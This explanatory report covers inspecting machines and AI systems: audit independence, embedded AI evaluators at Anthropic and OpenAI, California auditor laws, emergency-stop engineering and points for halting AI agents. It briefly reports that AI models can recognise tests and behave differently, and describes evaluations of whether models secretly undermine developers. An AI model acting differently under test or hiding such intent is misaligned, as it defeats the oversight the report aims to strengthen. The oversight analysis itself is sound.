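The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

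Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which had become harder to hide.

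Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. These firms could measure accurately when they had reason to, so the old terms were a large part of the problem. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A reform that copied only one of them might do much less.

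### A car that recognised its test

An honest, well-paid inspector could still have passed Volkswagen's diesel cars. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation (2015), Volkswagen's software detected this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

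Engineers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, though both had met it on the rollers. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

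Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would have found nothing, because the test itself triggered the good behaviour. AI models can also recognise tests, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes research in which models behaved differently when they recognised one.

The same thing can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the robots' maintenance mode limits them to 0.5 metres per second so that technicians can work safely. A robot that stops in time in that mode may not stop in time at its full speed of 1.5 metres per second, when its braking distance is about nine times as long. The hospital should therefore have some tests done during an ordinary shift, while the robot is making a delivery in its normal mode.

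### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders inspecting an advanced AI model depend on its developer for nearly everything they see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that these inspectors often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, began letting some evaluators work inside their companies.

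Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic worries the design could leak because the evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when an assessment really needs them.

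Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what it and its evaluators understand about its systems. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind, and Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. The fourth, Goodfire, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer,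 but it is closer to consultancy than inspection.

The terms differ a great deal, even within one company:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk assessors can see | Its findings, without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
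| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Evidence on four agreed claims, over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of one group of tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

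OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also points out that nobody has set standards for this kind of work, but the lack of standards doesn't explain why the access is narrower than Altman promised or than Anthropic has already given METR.

Restrictions on whom evaluators can talk to are particularly harmful because they make it harder to find problems that nobody has thought to ask about. At Boeing, an outside examiner who saw only the files and people the company had selected would probably have missed the test pilot's slow response to MCAS.

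A narrow inspection can be useful if its report states clearly what it covered. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to test. One is that training did not give the models an incentive to undermine their developers, and another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

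### What evaluators can publish

Negotiators had trouble agreeing on the right to publish. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since details of how a company trains a model may be both commercially valuable and relevant to the model's risks.

Anthropic's agreement with METR handles the conflict fairly well. Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information but cannot veto a finding, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the removed information. Readers therefore have some warning if Anthropic removes too much.

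Apollo has weaker terms. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers may learn that something is missing but not how serious it is.

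Three former OpenAI safety researchers argue that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things, as thezvi reports. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, so they are not neutral, but Apollo's own published terms support much of their complaint.

Technology can sometimes reduce the trade-off between inspectors' access and secrecy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, which works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini model with questions that Google could not see. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a protected area of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google could not prepare the model for the questions, and AVERI never obtained the model. However, AVERI reported to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so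 the public learned that the method worked but not how safe Gemini was.

### Payment and the fear of losing access

METR says on its website that it takes no payment for evaluating companies' models. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies, not AI companies.

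Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic both chose the evaluator and pays it. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, and Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that the company would prefer evaluators to be funded from a shared pool or by government.

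A shared pool would relieve only part of the pressure. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. METR takes no money from those companies, but they could end its access, which would leave it little to evaluate.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard the same worry from other evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she asks what evaluators avoid saying so that they will be let back in. In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI evaluation with the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

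The Gujarat experiment suggests that someone other than the company should choose and pay the evaluator. But its results may not carry over fully to AI. A second team can measure a chimney's smoke the next day and compare the number with a legal limit. There is no agreed measure of whether a model would undermine its developers, so poor evaluations are much harder to catch. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have proposed giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff, which would partly make up for this. If two groups examined the same model separately and reached different conclusions, readers would know that at least one of them had missed something.

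### California's rules for AI auditors

California began to regulate auditors in September 2026, when it passed two laws. CBS News describes them as an attempt to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology.

SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows them to charge market rates to the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A company can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year, and the auditors in Gujarat were under that same pressure.

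AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register for anyone who sells audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work or look for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking such a job, but the final version does not.

The most useful part of AB 1405 for an outsider is its list of what an audit report must contain. Besides the results, the auditor must describe anything within the agreed scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. The auditor gives the report to the company, so a customer should ask the company for the full document rather than accept a summary.

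Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, nor does SB 53. Companies do have a mild incentive to get one, because a court may consider an audit if someone sues the company over harm caused by its AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts might treat it as a mitigating factor. This could encourage companies to get careful audits, or to buy the cheapest one that would look good in court.

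The system is also not running yet. An order from Governor Gavin Newsom brought several deadlines forward, and Asianet Newsable (2026) gives 1 May 2027 for the expert credential criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. Any claim in December 2026 to be a state-approved AI auditor under these laws is therefore false.

In November a panel appointed by Newsom proposed going much further, with compulsory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. The testing would cover a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting them hire their own.

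Assigning auditors to companies is the proposal with the best evidence behind it, but it is only an option for the state to consider. It would remove much of an auditor's reason to please the company, particularly if the state also controlled the fees and had a second team check some of the work. The proposals still need legislation.

Compulsory audits also have drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. His colleague Miranda Bogen argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do unless other measures back them up. The two field experiments support her, since the inspectors in California could fine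 employers and the regulator in Gujarat could punish the worst polluters. Without a regulator to act on the report, an AI auditor with excellent access might find a serious fault but not get it fixed.

### Questions to ask of an inspection report

Suppose the robots' maker sends the hospital a report from an inspection company, which tested five of the 20 robots and found no faults. If two of the 20 had broken sensors, a random sample of five would miss both 55% of the time. If the maker picked the five, the result would be even weaker evidence that the other 15 have no faults.

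Before relying on this report, or on one about an AI agent, a reader should ask:

- Which units and which software version did the inspector test, and what has changed since?
- Who picked the units and the date?
- Could the maker have prepared for the test, or could the product have recognised it?
- What did the inspector ask to see and not get?
- Who chose and paid the inspector, and who decides whether to hire them again?
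- Could the maker remove anything from the report or delay it?
- What did the inspector find, and who checked that the maker had fixed it?

Inspections that never find a fault also deserve suspicion. At one hidden fault per 100,000 hours, the hospital's fleet should develop about 0.73 faults a year. Nearly half of all years would pass without a fault, but five years in a row without one would happen by luck only about one time in 38, so either the sensors are better than the maker estimated or the tests are missing faults.

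To test whether inspections catch a disconnected sensor, the hospital can unplug the sensor on one robot, keep that robot away from patients, and put it in line for the next inspection without telling the inspector. If the robot passes, the earlier clean reports are very weak evidence that the sensors were working.

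## Checking that a machine can be stopped safely

Months may pass between inspections, and a robot can go wrong on any day in between with a patient in front of it. Someone or something then has to stop it. The maker of the hospital's robots will probably point to the red button on each one. Before relying on that button, the hospital should check five things, in this order:

1. What the safe state is, and whether the robot will stay in it
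2. How long the robot takes to reach it
3. Who may trigger the stop, and what sign would tell them to
4. Whether the stop shares parts with the system it has to stop
5. When someone last tried it

### A safe state that lasts

A delivery robot can do harm even when it is standing still with its brake on. The robot that let a patient out of the locked ward was stopped in the doorway. A robot can also do harm by stopping across a fire exit or in front of the only lift. The hospital should therefore ask for a list of places where the robots must not stop, and find out what a robot does if it receives a stop command in one of them.

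The safe state also has to last. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, in July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes the engineer had set could not hold the train without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters cut its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, switched off its electrical breakers. The air slowly leaked out, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

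The hospital's robots need a brake that holds without power, such as one that springs press on and electricity holds off. If the brake needed electricity to hold, a robot whose battery went flat on a ramp would roll away.

Some machines need power to stop in a controlled way. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories according to what happens to the power.

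| Stop category | What happens | Effect on a hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once | The brake alone stops the robot, perhaps with a jolt |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | The robot slows smoothly and then cannot move |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a halt and the power stays on | The robot slows smoothly and can set off again |

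An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 leaves the motors live, which suits ordinary pauses, such as letting a bed go by, but the machine could start again while someone was reaching under it. According to Perez, a related standard requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop, and that the stop override everything else the machine is doing.

Category 0 is the better choice if the control software might be at fault, because the software plays no part in it. However, its abrupt stop may tip a tall load. Category 1 avoids this only if the software brakes the machine. In case it doesn't, the maker can add a separate timer that cuts the power after two seconds regardless.

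### How far the robot travels first

A robot keeps moving at full speed until the stop command takes effect, and then needs some distance to brake. If its speed is *v*, the delay is *t* and it slows at a steady rate *a*, the total distance is

vt + v²/(2a).

Suppose the hospital's robots brake at 1 metre per second squared. The button on the robot takes 0.2 seconds to work. A command from the control room takes 2 seconds, because it has to pass through the dispatch program and the wireless network. From the top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the distances are:

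- Local button: 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/2 = 0.3 + 1.125, or about 1.4 metres
- Remote command: 1.5 × 2 + 1.5²/2 = 3 + 1.125, or about 4.1 metres

The braking distance is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the delay.

| Conditions | Local button | Remote command |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, dry floor | 1.4 m | 4.1 m |
| Half speed, dry floor | 0.4 m | 1.8 m |
| Full speed, wet floor that halves the braking | 2.6 m | 5.3 m |

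These figures leave out the time a person takes to react. A nurse who takes four seconds to press the local button adds 6 metres to the stopping distance, for a total of 7.4 metres. Neither button would help a patient standing 3 metres ahead, who has to rely on the protective sensor. A patient walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers about 2.6 metres in the 1.7 seconds it takes to stop, so the sensor has to react when they are 4 metres apart, not 1.4.

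Perez points out that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but rules can limit its speed so that it can stop soon enough. Similarly, if the hospital had to rely on the remote command and wanted the robots to stop within 1.4 metres, it would have to limit them to about 0.6 metres per second. It should also measure the actual stopping distance with a fully loaded robot on a freshly mopped floor.

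### A button that nobody pressed

An escalator has about the simplest stop control of any machine. The danger is visible, and anyone may press the red button. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Perez reports that people passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator.

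*Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, in Elevator World, reports that about a dozen people walked past a man who had fallen on an escalator before someone called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Two people had briefly tried to pull him free, but apparently did not think of pressing the stop button.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and another rider pressed the stop button, as Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman escaped with a hand injury.

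The campaign may well have helped, but two incidents can't show that it did. In July the person who pressed the button was just ahead of her at the bottom of the escalator, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and so was probably close to the button. In February the people passing were on a staircase alongside, before dawn. *Escalator Safety* (2026), from the neighbouring City of Cambridge, advises people to notice where the buttons are on the way to the escalator. This is sensible, because few people will search for a button once someone is screaming.

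Publicizing a stop button also invites misuse. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled someone. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in a single year. A needless stop matters much less on a robot moving at walking pace, so the hospital should let anyone press the button, including patients and visitors.

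A mistaken shutdown at a refinery can cause an accident, so it makes sense to restrict who can order one. US rules give the job to qualified operators. But the person who sees the danger may then have to find an operator and persuade them. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

People also need a sign that they can't easily explain away. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The instruction "Stop the robot if it touches anyone" would leave nurses less room for this kind of mistake than "Stop the robot if it behaves abnormally".

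### Two breakers that failed together

The reactor at Salem Unit 1, a nuclear power station in New Jersey, had two circuit breakers for emergency shutdown. Opening either one would cut the power that held up the control rods, which would then drop into the reactor and stop the chain reaction. On 25 February 1983, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system correctly sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*.

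In *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traced the failure to a small mechanism in each breaker that turned the automatic signal into movement. Both mechanisms were badly worn, mainly because of poor lubrication and maintenance. The station had never had a preventive maintenance programme for the breakers. This was a common-cause failure, since the same neglect disabled both breakers.

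The manual control worked because it also operated a second mechanism in each breaker. Three days earlier, on 22 February, both breakers had failed to respond to an automatic signal, but nobody noticed because operators shut the reactor down by hand. The utility discovered this failure on 26 February, when questions from the NRC led it to look again at the computer's record of events.

The date of the last successful test would have been falsely reassuring, because both breakers had worked on 20 February, two days before they failed. Earlier trouble at the station's other reactor was a better guide. One breaker there had failed a test in August 1982, and one had failed to open in January 1983 when the reactor needed to shut down. Technicians then cleaned and lubricated the mechanisms at Unit 1, but did not follow the manufacturer's latest advice. The work orders classed the job as unrelated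 to safety, so it did not get a quality review.

The utility fitted new mechanisms, which the manufacturer had operated 25 times each without a failure, and tested them ten more times in the breakers. Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* records that the utility also proposed testing the automatic mechanism every 31 days. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, plants with this type of breaker had to make the automatic signal operate the second mechanism as well, and plants had to test the different ways of tripping the reactor separately. The separate tests matter because the manual control at Salem operated both mechanisms at once, so a tester who used it could not tell which one had opened the breaker.

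At an NRC meeting on the lessons of Salem, W. Kerr asked how adding a different shutdown mechanism would fix a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. The question was fair, since a badly run plant may neglect the new equipment too. But the second mechanism worked on both days under the same management, which is good evidence that a different design helps. A second mechanism would not help if the breaker itself jammed, because both mechanisms act on the same breaker.

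The hospital should find out whether the red button cuts the motor power directly or sends a request to the computer that steers the robot. If it sends a request, a frozen computer would disable both the steering and the stop. The maker can test this by raising a robot's wheels off the floor, freezing its software while they turn, and pressing the button. After any real emergency stop, someone should also check the log to see whether the protective sensor ought to have acted first.

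### When stopping is itself the danger

Abruptly stopping a chemical plant to prevent an accident can cause one, because the process holds materials that are hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Closing the wrong valve first can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so engineers work out the order of the shutdown in advance. If operators don't respond to an alarm, an automatic system closes the valves in that order, with relief valves and physical containment as further protection. Engineers also design many plants so that losing power or a signal moves the process towards its safe state.

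When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX "effective immediately", it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, because an aircraft has to land before it can be stopped safely.

A robotaxi can stop within seconds, but often not in a good place. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

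Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars stopped for two minutes or more and needed outside help 1,593 times. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of Waymo cars stopped in intersections. City officials struggled to reach the company until the mayor called personally. Waymo's representative acknowledged that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

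Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time across all its cities. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each worker on duty. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but many needed it at once during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo says it designed the confirmation checks early on and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

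CBS News blames the loss of mobile coverage, while Waymo blames the number of requests. Either way, the cars had no good fallback when nobody answered. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's definition of a safe state for automated cars needs a minimum standard, and questions whether a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane should count as fully able to manage without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order.

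Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection. Pulling over is the better first defence because extra staff can't help a car that can't reach them.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, which are sensible fixes for one cause of stranding. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 also stranded dozens of Waymo's cars in the Presidio area of San Francisco, and that some ran out of power and needed towing.

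The hospital can simulate the power cut on a small scale by switching off the robots' wireless network on one floor at a quiet time. Robots that freeze could block a corridor just when staff need to move patients. Driving to the nearest marked bay would be better. But a robot with a blind sensor should stop on the spot, so the robots need a different response to each fault.

### Stopping one train among many

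A train that has stopped safely may still be in the path of the next one. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile unless a signal box was nearer. On the way, the guard clipped detonators to the rail. These small charges exploded under the wheels of a following train, and a driver who heard one had to stop and then go forward cautiously. If no other signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

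As trains became faster, guards had to walk too far for this to be practical. Crews can now call the signaller, or clip a wire across the rails, which automatically sets the signals behind the train to danger.

Treating a missing message as a sign of danger suits a railway because signals keep other trains away from one that has stopped. Waymo's cars followed a similar rule when they waited for an answer at junctions where the traffic lights were out, but nothing kept other traffic away from them.

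Passengers cannot always stop a modern train themselves. If someone uses the alarm between stations, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This is sensible, but passengers need to know that someone has heard them. In two London incidents, the alarms worked but nobody told the passengers so. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers used the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 people got themselves out of a train that was partly in a tunnel.

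The hospital's robots should therefore light up or sound a tone as soon as someone presses the stop button. Otherwise a nurse who sees a robot roll on for another metre may think the button has failed and step in front of the robot. The robot also needs to signal to the dispatch program that it has stopped, so that the program can send others by another route. Any robot following at full speed needs a gap of at least 1.4 metres in case the one ahead stops suddenly.

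### Malware in a safety system

In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Attackers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez reports that people discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

The plant was fortunate that the attack failed in this way. If the attackers had quietly disabled the controllers, the plant might have run normally until an emergency, with nothing to shut it down. A probability of failure on demand, such as 1 in 100, is a poor measure of this danger because it describes accidental faults, and an attacker can disable every controller at once and choose when to do it.

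The safest emergency button for the hospital's robots works through its own wires and a simple switch that no network command can reach. The protective sensor probably needs software, so the hospital should ask who can change that software from outside and how anyone would notice an unauthorised change.

### Disabling machines from a distance

Remote disabling means stopping or restricting a system by a software command sent over a network. It is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, but very useful when a whole fleet has the same fault. Suppose an update makes all 20 robots in a fleet misjudge distances. If staff need three minutes to find and stop each one, the last robot will run for an hour. A remote command could stop them all within seconds.

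A command can also limit a machine without stopping it. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over a steering feature, but left them on the road and sent them an update that added driver alerts and restrictions.

California has given local emergency officials a similar power over robotaxis. They can declare a closed zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the car by hand. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for the emergency provisions.

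The 30-second rule addresses the city's trouble in reaching Waymo during the power cut. The two-minute rule will work less well in heavy traffic. Three days after the provisions took effect, some Waymo cars were stuck with no power after the fireworks, and no command could have made them drive away.

Remote disabling is useful because it can stop many robots at once, but this also makes mistakes more serious. A technician who selects the wrong menu item might stop all 20 robots during a fire evacuation, while a visitor who presses a robot's button by accident stops only that robot. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting one person stop the robots on a single ward but requiring a second person to confirm a stop across the whole building. The second person would have to answer quickly, or the safeguard would delay a necessary stop.

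Intruders are a further risk, because anyone who steals the right password gets the same power as the owner. The harm they can do depends on what the command allows. An intruder who can only send robots to a parking bay can disrupt deliveries, but one who can also steer the robots or replace their software could injure someone. A vehicle on a motorway needs even tighter limits, since cutting its engine at speed would be dangerous. A safer command would prevent the vehicle from starting again after its next stop.

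Even the rightful holder of a shutdown command may abuse it. A lender could immobilise the car of someone who had missed a payment and needed to reach a hospital, or a maker could disable a hospital's robots during a dispute over a bill. The hospital could demand a local override, but it might then use it to keep dangerous robots working. A better arrangement would let either the hospital or the maker stop the robots for a stated safety reason, and have an outside inspector decide when they could restart if the two disagreed.

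Restarting a stopped machine should depend on evidence that someone has dealt with the fault. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 and set no date for its return. Airlines could fly it again only after modifying the battery system by an approved method.

Remote disabling is worth having for a fleet of machines that share software and work out of sight of their operators. It adds little to a single machine with an operator standing beside it, because the operator can reach the stop button sooner and the machine may be safer without a network connection.

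## Checking that software and AI agents can be stopped

The five checks on the robots' stop button also apply to software, but most are harder to carry out. A trading program can send thousands of orders in the second or two that a nurse may have to react to a robot moving at walking pace. A hospital can count its 20 robots, but a program's owner may have forgotten some of the copies that are running. After a program is stopped, other companies' computers can also keep processing the payments, messages and orders it has already sent.

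### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges cost it more than $460 million. The trouble began with a software update, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

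The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether the old code still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the old code, and reused the on-off setting that had once activated it.

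Knight began copying the new code to its eight servers on 27 July. A technician missed one of them, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

When the new service started on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on the old code, which no longer had a counter to stop it. In response to 212 small customer orders, that server sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and made about 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

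Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error involving the old code. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

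Technicians trying to fix the problem then made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so orders arriving there activated the old code too. The mistake was understandable, since the new code was the most recent change, but the program was still trading while they looked for the cause. Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and had not told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They would probably have done better to disconnect it before looking for the cause.

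### Limits that act faster than people

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. If someone had taken one minute to notice the problem and press a perfect stop button, Knight would already have built up about $150 million in unwanted positions.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but had not connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. At the average rate the positions grew, a connected limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

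The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 requiring this kind of control. Brokers must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear mistaken or duplicated. The checks must happen before an order reaches the market, and the broker must control them directly. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case under the rule.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

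Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. These firms must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat itself. At the limit, the system switches off until a designated person turns it back on. A limit like this might well have caught Knight's fault, because the old code was filling the same 212 orders over and over.

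A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell what it had already bought. An automatic limit is therefore more useful than a kill button for fast actions that nobody can undo. The button still helps with faults the limit does not detect, such as a program sending customers' details to the wrong people.

An office can apply the same idea to an AI agent that pays the office's suppliers. If the bank caps payments from the agent's account at $5,000 a day, the office can lose at most $5,000 a day through that account, however fast the agent works. A cap written only into the agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that limit.

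### Where someone can halt an AI agent

Perez explains that when the model in an AI agent produces a request to send an email, no email is sent until the program with access to the email account carries out the request. That program is conventional software, so someone can stop it by conventional means, whatever the model produces.

Perez lists six places to halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply. For an office, it is easier to group some of these together and count outside accounts separately:

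| What someone cuts off | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model service | The model's developer or a hosting company | The program, and any instructions the model has already issued |
| The running program | The office or its cloud company | Other copies of the program, and the model for all its other users |
| The credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys the program uses | The office | The program, which may retry or use a different tool |
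| An outside account, such as a bank account | The bank or other provider, and the office as its customer | The agent's work in every other account |
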